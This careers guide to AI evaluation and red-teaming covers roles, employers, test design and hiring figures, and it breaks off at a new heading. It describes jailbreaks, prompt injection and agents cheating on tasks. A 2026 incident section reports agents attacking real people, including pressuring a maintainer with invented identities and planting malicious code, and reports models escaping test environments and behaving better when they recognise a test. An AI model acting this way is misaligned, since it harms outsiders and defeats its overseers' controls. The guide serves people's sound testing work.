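# Careers in AI Model Evaluation and Red-Teaming

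## What evaluators and red-teamers do, and who employs them

Evaluators measure what an AI system can do and what it tends to do. Red-teamers search for inputs or situations in which the system fails or causes harm, ideally before anyone else finds them. The systems are mostly large language models, programs like ChatGPT and Claude that answer in ordinary language. Many now also work as agents, using tools such as a web browser or a command line to take many steps towards a goal. The companies that build these models test them before and after release, and government bodies and independent organisations test many of the same models from outside.

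Companies publish some of the results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. They also compare results with their safety frameworks, the written policies that link test results to release decisions and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as trained refusals or output filters.

### One question, several tests

*A starter guide for model evaluations*, which the testing organisation Apollo Research wrote for newcomers, defines an evaluation as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model will help someone write malware. That question is too vague to measure, so someone has to decide which version of the model to test, with which tools, helping what sort of person, and compared with what that person could do alone.

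Evaluators can use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An evaluator might write three hundred harmful requests, run several models on the same list and count how often each one complies. The company can then compare a model's compliance rate with that of last year's model. A sensible list also includes innocent requests that sound alarming, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. OpenAI's advert for a *Red Team Specialist* in cybersecurity testing includes both correct refusal and over-refusal among the things to measure.

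A red-teamer tries an approach, reads the model's reply and adjusts until something works or time runs out, rather than following a fixed list of tests. They hope to find a jailbreak, an input that makes the model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. One jailbreak that produces malware proves that the model can write it for a determined user, but not how often an ordinary user would see it. A red-teamer who finds nothing has proved less, since a longer or cleverer search might have succeeded. Apollo's guide treats red-teaming and benchmarking as two kinds of evaluation and gives opposite advice for them. It advises benchmark writers to touch the model as little as possible while writing the tasks, so that the tasks don't fit the quirks of that one model, and red-teamers to play with it constantly. Many projects mix the two.

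Evaluators may also run human uplift studies, which test how much a model helps people do a harmful task. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these studies alongside benchmarks and red-teaming in its account of what the EU's code of practice expects of AI developers. To study malware, evaluators could give programmers of modest skill a harmless substitute task, let half of them use the model, and compare how far the two groups get.

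All of these formats can test either capability or propensity. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something at all, such as write working malware. The evaluator therefore tries to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. A propensity evaluation tests whether the model tends to do something when it could. For example, the evaluator might give an agent a routine programming job in which sabotage would be a convenient shortcut, and watch what it does. A model can have a capability without the propensity to use it. In the guide's example, a model might be able to design a new pandemic virus but never do so in practice. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley best known for measuring capabilities, reports in its 2026 advert *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* that it has begun to measure propensities too, along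 with "monitorability", roughly how well an overseer can follow what a model is doing.

Testing what a model can do is also different from testing its safeguards. The person in the OpenAI post has to do both, finding out what the company's models could do for real attackers and whether the safeguards hold as those attackers become more sophisticated. If a model refuses every task in a capability test, it will look incapable, even though the test has measured only its tendency to refuse. Evaluators therefore try to prevent refusals when they measure ability, and turn every safeguard back on when they measure protection.

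Even a clear failure needs interpreting. A model that recites the code of a famous old computer virus has failed the benchmark, but it has given an attacker nothing that a search engine would not. OpenAI wants its specialist to separate such cases from real risk by asking whether the attack is feasible and reliable, how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, and what is available elsewhere. Any test of behaviour also covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Apollo acknowledges this in its guide and advises against making high-confidence statements based on evaluations alone.

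### Who produces what

A serious answer to the malware question usually takes several people. Their jobs are easiest to tell apart by what each person would deliver.

| Role | What the person would hand over in the malware case |
|---|---|
| Evaluation research scientist | A precise version of the question, a test design and a conclusion |
| Evaluation or infrastructure engineer | Software that runs the model through the tasks, and records that others can check |
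| Red-teamer | Jailbreaks that worked, with an account of how |
| Subject expert (here, in cybersecurity) | A verdict on whether the code works and gives an attacker anything new |
| Risk assessor | A judgement on whether the remaining danger is low enough for release |
| Human-data lead | A pool of suitable programmers, with their attempts and ratings |
| Contractor | Attacks, task solutions or ratings, for a fee and a limited time |

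Research scientists and research engineers differ mainly in what they are responsible for. According to its 2026 *Misuse Red Team* advert, the AI Security Institute (the British government's testing body, usually called UK AISI) expects scientists to choose the questions, design the experiments and take responsibility for the conclusions. Engineers build the systems and are responsible for their speed, reliability and reproducibility. The institute lets people alternate between the two roles, and according to Apollo's guide, most skilled evaluators are decent at both.

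METR's evaluation execution job shows how broad the middle ground can be. Whoever holds it runs models on tasks, reads the transcripts for bugs, designs the graphs and writes up the conclusions for system cards, regulators and social media. Closer to pure engineering, METR (2026) advertised for someone to maintain its cloud services, where many thousands of containers run at once. A container is a sealed-off software environment, and an evaluation may run each attempt at a task in its own container. This work matters to the science because an agent whose container crashed can look, in the data, exactly like an agent that could not do the task.

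A red-teamer's report matters as much as a successful attack, because the report lets somebody fix the problem. UK AISI asks its red-teamers for reports that will guide the developers of safeguards, and they also write software that attacks models automatically. OpenAI's specialist spends part of the time on the company's bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws that meet set rules.

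Subject experts make judgements that a scoring rule cannot. UK AISI has a chemistry and biology team that assesses both what AI can do in scientific research and how people might misuse it (AI Security Institute, 2026). A typical job title, from an AI Security Institute advert, is *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. Expertise outside weapons and code can also be relevant. Writing in SC Media, Microsoft's red team argued for psychologists because people turn to chatbots when distressed, and testing those conversations takes someone who knows how distressed people behave.

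Risk assessors start once the measurements are available, and their work is closer to an actuary's than a hacker's. Google DeepMind's advert for a *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance* describes a job working on the company's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). The scientist works out how severe a threat is, which countermeasures suit it, and whether the remaining risk is low enough for a given kind of deployment. A related DeepMind job, which the Effective Altruism website listed in July 2026, involves using forecasting and scenario planning to measure risk before and after countermeasures.

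"Human data" is the industry's term for the answers, ratings and attempts that people supply. An older hiring notice from METR describes a Human Data Lead who recruits and manages skilled contractors, because good feedback on what agents did was scarce. Contractors have little in common beyond their type of contract. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies rely on contracted experts, permanent staff, volunteers, crowd workers and ordinary users. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) notes that Anthropic once enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers, who both attacked the model and rated the harm in its answers.

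### The employers

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft test their own models and decide what to do about the results. Staff there can follow a problem they find until it is fixed.

Government institutes test advanced AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to several models before release. It shares its findings with the leading companies, British officials and allied governments, according to the *Expression of Interest* notice for its red team. That red team has three parts. One attacks the safeguards against human misuse, one looks for signs that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and one tests the controls meant to contain such a model. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

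Outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are nonprofits or companies that test models they did not build. METR says on its *Careers* page that its subject is the risk of losing control of AI. It measures what AI systems can do autonomously, studies how well they can evade monitoring, and publishes risk assessments.

Some commercial employers are more peripheral. Gillespie and colleagues mention small AI security firms, such as Mindgard and Hidden Layer, that sell testing to businesses without their own red team, and data-work vendors, often overseas, that supply large numbers of workers. Research institutes also hire, and competitions and bug bounties pay some people who have no employer in the field.

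These groups differ considerably in pay and independence, and the divisions between them are changing. METR now places some of its own researchers inside AI companies. According to its *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* advert, they investigate incidents and test the systems that monitor agents.

### Why the titles are a poor guide

METR uses the title "Member of Technical Staff" for both the person who runs its evaluations and its incident investigator. An earlier list of METR vacancies had more informative titles, including "Researcher, Model Evaluations" and "Model Interaction Contractor". OpenAI's red-team specialist works in the Intelligence and Investigations department, which mainly detects and stops abuse. At Google DeepMind, the title of a job that includes red-teaming may not mention it. The company's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations* advert describes one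 engineer who builds evaluations, does red-teaming and then builds the defences.

Other jobs are closer to conventional security. In 2026, the Alan Turing Institute in London recruited for an Offensive Security Unit, part of a government programme on AI security. Still other jobs are closer to content safety. Gillespie and colleagues found red-teamers in responsible-AI groups, legal and compliance departments, and trust and safety departments, which deal with harmful content and conduct on a platform. Candidates will miss a fair part of the market if they search only for "red team" or "evaluations", and employers who advertise only under those terms will miss some candidates.

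### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The phrase is American. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) dates its formal use by the US military to the 1960s, when a red team played the Soviet Union. The exercise was meant to make planners face an opponent who thought differently from them. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red teams to challenge its own assumptions.

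Computer security had borrowed the idea by then. Majumdar and colleagues write that in the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems, and that in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for much the same purpose. Security red-teaming grew to include tricking employees and walking into buildings. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on AI threats, still drew on this tradition when it proposed red-team exercises for AI. It singled out AI in cyber attack and defence, and adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that fool a trained model.

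Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2019. Its leader, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, recalled in CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) an old joke that the whole profession was small enough to fit on a 14-foot catamaran. His team attacked machine-learning systems much as security teams attacked other systems, until GPT-4 arrived and the team's main tool stopped working.

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to attack GPT-4, looking beyond security to fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. *AI Red Teaming* (2023), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, puts the number of recruits at 41. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) gives the number as 50 and profiles one of them, a professor of chemical engineering who got the model to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon.

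Chatbots changed red-teaming in several ways. People could now attack a system without writing code. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers, some of them children, tried to make chatbots misbehave. The challenges described in CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* include getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Failure had come to include bias, bad advice and hateful text, and Susanna Ray reports in Microsoft's own account that this pushed the company's red team well beyond security.

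Whether an AI model has failed a red-team test can be a matter of opinion. Readers may disagree about whether an answer is hateful, whereas a security tester can check whether an intruder has reached a password file. Gillespie and colleagues point out that red-teamers had to invent their own lists of harms, which are strikingly similar to those used by social media moderators. This similarity is the main reason experience in content moderation has some value in red-teaming.

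A model may also refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply with it on the next, so its flaws often appear only some of the time, whereas a flaw in older software was usually a fixed hole that someone could patch. In a 2026 interview with Jordyn Alger of *Security Magazine*, one security specialist described the aim as understanding how these systems fail and keeping the failures within acceptable bounds. This is partly a statistical task, which brings red-teaming closer to evaluation. According to the same interview, manipulating agents with words becomes an operational risk once they can reach data and take actions. The best-known case is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to take over its behaviour.

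Specialists still disagree about what kind of work AI red-teaming is. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) presents it as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming, and recommends adding AI expertise to security teams, which have more mature methods and already test the non-AI parts of a product. Majumdar and colleagues also want more of the discipline of security work, but they mainly object that companies attack finished models and neglect red-teaming's older purpose of questioning a plan before anyone builds it. They would bring in policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field where the system will be used. The case for treating red-teaming as security work looks stronger for agents, which can be hijacked much like other software, than for chatbots advising people in distress. For its cyber post, OpenAI will accept a candidate with deep expertise in either security or model evaluation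 and a working knowledge of the other.

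## How an evaluation or red-team project is carried out

Suppose again that a company is about to release a model and wants to know whether it would help someone write malware. The evaluation team settles the exact question, gets access to the model, builds tasks or briefs testers, tries to bring out the model's full ability, runs the tests, reads the records, grades the results, writes them up and presents them to the decision-makers. A best-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes, covers most of these steps for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it is the first guide from the network, whose ten members include Kenya and the United States. Teams don't always follow the steps in order, because one odd transcript can force them to rebuild their tasks.

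### The question and the model

A team usually starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm to whom, and how. A novice who wants to extort money and a professional who wants to work faster pose different threats and require different tests. For the novice, the team must find out whether the model can take someone with no skill all the way to a working program. For the professional, the number of hours the model saves matters more.

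*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company designs campaigns with outside experts. OpenAI's staff choose the initial topics, since they have seen the early results and know what the new model should be better at. The experts then narrow or widen the list. The topics determine whom the company recruits. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. For DALL-E 3, which makes images, experience with misinformation and bias was more relevant.

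The team must also decide which version of the model to test. Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access, each with a drawback.

| What testers get | What they can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| An early model without safeguards | Emerging abilities and the underlying risk | Abilities that appear only after further training |
| An unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals work | How safe the finished product will be |
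| An unreleased model with most safeguards | Whether the filters around the model work | Enforcement that starts at launch, such as action against abusive accounts |
| The released product | How the whole system holds up | The chance to fix a flaw before users meet it |

For the malware project, testing an early version of the model would help answer the capability question, and testing a nearly finished one would help assess the safeguards. Outside evaluators often have to take what the company offers, which is typically limited access, limited technical information and little time. Some companies have begun to offer more. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders could understand its systems nearly as well as its staff do. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no shares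 in the company they assess.

### Building tasks and briefing testers

A red-team lead spends much of this stage writing instructions. OpenAI's instructions may cover what the model can do, which safeguards it has, how to use the interface, which risks to test first and how to record a finding. When the company is looking for unfamiliar risks, it keeps the instructions open-ended so that people can explore. In a more structured campaign, it specifies the threats and the format of the results.

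The interface affects what testers find. Someone with programming access can send a model thousands of prompts automatically, while someone using the ordinary product sees roughly what a customer would. OpenAI has also used special platforms that show several answers side by side. The company commonly asks testers for the prompt and the answer, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasoning behind the rating, so a screenshot alone leaves out most of what it needs.

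Evaluators who write tasks for agents have to test the tasks as well as the model. If a missing file makes a task impossible, every model will fail it and look harmless. If the answer is in a folder that the agent can open, a weak model may look dangerous. Agents are good at finding such shortcuts. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Scores that are all zero or suddenly perfect are a reason to suspect the task. The simplest precaution is to have a person solve the task by the intended route first.

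### Elicitation and running

Weak elicitation is harder to notice than a broken task because it produces only a plausible, modest score. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user with a question would. An agent also needs a harness, or scaffold, the software that passes it information and carries out its requests to use tools. Anthropic points out in its engineering guidance that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. A clumsy harness can therefore make a capable model look poor.

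Results also depend on how much computing power the model is allowed to use. UK AISI found that raising the usual caps changed the measured capability of agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the leading models appeared to be improving. A report that a model failed to produce working malware means little unless it also gives the compute limit and the tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a success proves the model has at least that much ability. A failure is better evidence that the model lacks the ability when evaluators have made several serious attempts with good tools and a high compute limit.

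Running the tests is mostly engineering. At METR, the evaluation execution staff connect each new model to METR's own scaffolds. They need to work out from logs why an unfamiliar system has slowed down or stopped. They also have to keep track of several projects, because METR can have many evaluations running at once, as it did during its recent work on company risk reports. Each run costs money, so someone must also decide when to stop. UK AISI has released a tool that keeps running a test where the estimate is still uncertain and stops where it is precise or stable enough.

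### Reading transcripts and grading

A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote and did in one run. If an agent scored zero, the transcript may show whether the agent could not do the task, declined to try or ran out of budget. A long run can fill hundreds of pages, so evaluators increasingly use software, which often uses a model itself, to pick out the passages worth reading.

Grading starts with a precise definition of a pass and a fail, which Anthropic asks researchers to provide in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for applicants to a grant programme. In the malware project, graders need rules for code that almost works, code found in any textbook, and answers that open with a refusal but then explain everything. An automatic grader that searches for apologies would count that last kind of answer as safe. Teams can catch such errors by having people grade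 a sample without seeing the automatic scores, then comparing the two sets of grades.

After a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI's staff work out which findings its policies cover and whether the model broke those policies. Where no policy applies, they have to consider writing one or changing how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues expect judging to get harder because, as answers become more sophisticated, graders will need more expertise to recognise the dangerous ones.

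### What 300 tries can show

If the team sends the nearly finished model 300 harmful requests and gets 12 harmful answers, the observed rate is 4%. A second batch of 300 would probably give a slightly different number, so the team should report a range. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%.

This range is wide enough to affect comparisons between models. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. If the predecessor had given 20 harmful answers to 300 requests, the new model would look much better. But two equally safe models would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in seven.

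If the team had found no harmful answers in 300 tries, it still could not report a rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of getting 300 harmless answers is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tries with no harmful answers.

An attack success rate of 1% may also be worse than it sounds, since attackers can try again. The chance that 100 independent tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 63% of the time.

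This arithmetic assumes the tries are independent, and they often aren't. The 300 requests might be 30 ideas, each worded ten ways. If one wording of an idea works, the others probably will too. With a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same idea, the usual correction for clustered samples reduces the 300 requests to the equivalent of about 55 independent tries, and the interval around 4% widens to roughly 1% to 13%.

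The attacker's attempts may not be independent either. Suppose one request in a hundred always works and the other ninety-nine never do. The average success rate is still 1%. An attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it a hundred times has a 1% chance of success, but an attacker who tries all hundred requests is certain to succeed. Real attackers also improve their chances by learning from refusals, though companies may cut their attempts short by closing their accounts.

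The interval also does not cover requests of a different kind. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* limits such statistical predictions to tasks drawn from the same set. For example, a team that wrote all 300 requests in English has learned little about how the model behaves in Thai.

### Writing up and briefing

A write-up should let readers judge how far they can rely on the result. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, the Canadian government's innovation department, asks evaluators to give enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. For the malware project, this would include the model version, the harness, the budget, the grading rule, the number of tries and what the team left out. UK AISI reported this kind of limit after testing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on simulated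 networks with no active defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes the institute as saying that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Evaluators may have to write up the same result in several versions. In the malware project, a product manager might need one page that gives the failure rate, its interval and the likely effect of a proposed fix, while the engineers who will make the fix need the 12 transcripts. Red-teamers also have to limit who sees a working jailbreak, because someone could use it before the company fixes the flaw. Evaluators often cannot control whether their findings change the release decision.

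OpenAI tries to reuse its red-teaming findings by turning them into tests that it can easily repeat. When red-teamers found gaps in DALL-E 3, the company used some of their prompts as seeds for GPT-4 to write many more. It then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the language model passing requests to DALL-E 3 refused or adequately rewrote those that broke OpenAI's policy. Some findings have also led OpenAI to investigate new questions. After testers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, the company built tests of whether one model could hide a message for another to read.

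Repeatable tests become less useful as models improve. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Once the best models solve nearly everything in the task set, their scores bunch at the top, and a small change in the data can shift the estimate a lot. METR describes the measure as close to saturation in its 2026 advert and is building a replacement, Time Horizon 2.0, which it expected to be running on models within 6 to 18 months. People in these jobs can expect to spend a good deal of their time replacing tests that no longer work.

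### When the test gets out

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems through an anonymity network, and staff stopped all the test runs within an hour of the alert. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had been comparing two simulated networks in which agents had to complete a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It had run seven models a total of 122 times, and in ten of those runs an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute's investigation found no resulting harm.

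*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total. One agent had left public messages with instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, so nine out of 43, or 21%, is not a reliable rate.

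No agent had broken out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to protect the institute's other systems. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. Both choices were common practice. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not finish the task within the intended limits. The prompt was only part of the explanation, since agents also exceeded those limits in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and no system monitored the runs live. UK AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

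UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. It then resumed most of its evaluation work. Staff therefore have more to do before a run starts. They have to justify internet access, which used to be the default in these tests, and check that an agent can solve the task by the intended route.

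Other organisations had similar trouble that summer. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its old transcripts, as it recounts in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It eventually identified four incidents, all in test environments from one outside partner. Anthropic found that Claude had been told in each case that it had no internet access, although a configuration error had connected it. These failures show that containment is part of an evaluator's job. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) sets the standard that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

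The July incident also shows how hard it is to interpret the behaviour of a model that suspects it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model again in a simulation of the incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on unsound grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

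Good behaviour in a test can also be misleading, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Recognising a test may not be difficult. When UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, the agent identified the institute by name despite the staff's initial countermeasures. Evaluators can search transcripts for remarks about being tested, or make the scenario more realistic and see whether the behaviour changes. Neither method is conclusive, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

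### Testing too late

A careful project may still come too late to be useful. If testers find a basic flaw in the week before launch, the company has to delay the product, patch over the flaw or release it anyway. Even a test done well before launch may miss some of the danger. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their systems.

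The most detailed account of late testing comes from China. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. They found the first participants through professional and social networks, then asked them to suggest others. The group included company red-teamers, outsourced testers, engineers who did red-teaming on the side, a product manager and five university researchers. More than half had under a year of experience, and only two were women. The 15 main interviews averaged 46 minutes. The researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts by theme and compared the labels across interviews.

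Participants describe work that is less adversarial than the job title suggests. One began by reading about new AI tools and possible threats, then met colleagues to plan tests, set up the environment, simulated attacks, analysed the results and sent other departments a report with suggested improvements. At a fashion company, the team divided up the parts of an app each day, attacked them and told colleagues where and how to fix the problems. These people did the work of a security blue team, which defends systems, as well as that of a red team, which attacks them. Others had much narrower jobs. On one social media platform, four people each checked AI-written comments for an assigned set of forbidden words, and they discussed little beyond their lists. An outside expert on a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to test whether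 the bot would repeat them.

Eleven participants described red-teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described red-teaming just before release. By then a serious finding could mean expensive rework, and some managers made clear they did not want one. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another team, working on a weather prediction system, showed that it could interfere with core functions, and the defenders had no way to repair the underlying flaw. The team's managers were at first amused by its fake disaster reports and thought of using them for publicity, but then angrily ordered the attacks to stop.

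Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. They also describe how compliance narrows the work. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the firm aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst. Working too closely with developers also made red-teamers less inventive, because those who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for the flaws that this knowledge suggested.

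Seventeen interviews, some with people recruited through other participants, cannot show how common any of this is, in China or elsewhere. The researchers also heard only the testers' side, and a manager may have had a better reason to stop an exercise than the tester knew. But late findings cause problems in any country, and any company with a launch date will face some of the same pressure. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development and studying the people who will use the product. Someone considering a job on a red team could ask when its last project started and whether the product could still be changed at that point.

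## How hiring has grown since 2023

There are no official figures for the number of AI evaluators or red-teamers, because occupational surveys have no category for them. Job titles also vary too much to count these jobs reliably by searching vacancies. The best available evidence is the staff numbers, budgets and job adverts that employers publish at irregular times and for their own purposes. These sources show clear growth from a very low base, with the American government's testing centre as the main exception.

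### Whose numbers to use

Job boards are among the quickest sources for an employer's headcount, but also among the least reliable. Simplify, a job-search site, lists METR as having 51 to 200 employees. Hirebase, another such site, lists 11 to 50, and a third, Jobera, listed 5 beside a METR advert that it still carried in June 2026. These figures don't overlap, so they can't be used to measure growth.

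Employers tend to describe themselves more accurately to applicants, because new hires will soon see how many colleagues they have. METR's *Technical Recruiter* advert, from 2024, describes a team of about 20, and its *Operations Lead* advert, from spring 2025, describes a team of about 25. The recruiter would be METR's first, which suggests that the organisation expected to keep hiring. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* advert, online in October 2025, names all 11 members of the evaluation team and their manager. This list is unusually useful because it excludes staff who do other work.

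The British AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million per financial year. Some of these staff work on remedies, such as better ways to control models, rather than on testing. In January 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it was advertising ten kinds of job, half of them for people to build or secure its software.

CAISI, the American centre, is easier to track through its budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, from July 2026, reports that the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. IFP, a think tank in Washington, includes a share of a government technology loan and puts the 2026 total at about $15 million.

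IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other internal costs. It adds 10% for further overheads, then 18% of the new total for contractors, grants and computing, which brings each post to about $454,000 ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18). On those assumptions, $15 million pays for about 33 people, including support staff. The $27 million that the president requested for fiscal 2027 would pay for about 59, and the $84 million that IFP thinks the centre needs would pay for about 185. The centre may have fewer staff than its budget allows if it struggles to recruit.

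The table lists these figures alongside an outsider's estimates from September 2025, which also cover the EU AI Office and some company teams.

| Employer | Date | Staff, money or openings | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | January 2024 | 10 kinds of post open | Own adverts |
| UK AISI | September 2025 | 50 technical staff, 25 others | Outside count |
| UK AISI | 2026 | More than 100 technical staff, £66m a year | Own website |
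| UK AISI | October 2026 | 8 listings, 4 of them only expressions of interest | Own job board |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10m a year, before the loan | News report |
| CAISI | September 2025 | 10 staff | Outside count |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2027 | $27m | Budget request |
| EU AI Office | September 2025 | 50 staff | Outside count |
| METR | 2024 | About 20 staff | Own advert |
| METR | April 2025 | About 25 staff, 10 openings | Own adverts |
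| METR | September 2025 | 31 staff | Outside count |
| Apollo Research | September 2025 | 19 technical staff | Outside count |
| Apollo Research | October 2025 | 11 evaluators and a manager | Own advert |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | 40 technical safety staff | Outside count |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | 30 technical safety staff | Outside count |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | 15 technical safety staff | Outside count |

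Growth is safest to judge from figures of the same kind. METR grew by about a quarter between 2024 and spring 2025, according to its own adverts. UK AISI seems to have doubled its technical staff between September 2025 and 2026, but the 2025 figure is an outsider's estimate and may have been too low. The company figures cover all technical safety research, so they are a poor guide to how many people test models.

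### The 2025 field count

The outside estimates come from an attempt to list every organisation that works on AI safety and add up their staff. The total for technical safety work was 620 full-time equivalents (two half-time employees count as one), usually rounded to 600. The same author had estimated about 300 in 2022, so the technical field seems to have doubled in three years. Non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, grew faster, from about 100 to nearly 500.

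The author found organisations using web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a report. The author then visited each organisation's website and estimated how many people worked there. This is a reasonable way to get a rough total, but it leaves plenty of room for error. Apart Research, a group that runs research events, appears in the list twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The list counts 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in California, but a member of the centre counted about 18. It also counts 25 people at a Cambridge centre where a researcher thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

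The count omits many people, including most Chinese groups and researchers who work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves that way. A professor who studies jailbreaks in an ordinary computer science department would probably not appear. Some of the doubling may reflect a more thorough search. The new count was 28% higher than the 484 technical staff that the author's 2022 model had predicted for 2025, but a longer list of organisations would have raised the total even if nobody had hired anyone.

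The count can't isolate evaluation jobs because it gives each organisation a single category. It lists UK AISI, METR and Apollo under evaluations, with 100 technical staff between them, including people at UK AISI who work on remedies. All 40 people at Anthropic appear under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, so the company's evaluators are counted in that field instead. The count also leaves out freelance red-teamers and most testers of harmful content.

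The list dates all three employers to 2023, so their 100 posts account for nearly a third of the apparent growth in technical staff since 2022. Evaluation probably grew at least as fast as the rest of the field.

The number of AI safety papers has also grown. A separate project used a language model to classify nearly 56,000 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. It found 101 safety papers in 2023 and 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Since 2019, 286 papers have dealt mainly with red-teaming and 55 with tests of dangerous capabilities. Of the 2026 papers whose full text the project could check, only about one in six had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, which supports the suspicion that the field count misses many people. But papers are a poor guide to jobs, because a doctoral student can publish several on jailbreaks without anyone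 creating a post for a red-teamer.

### What created the demand

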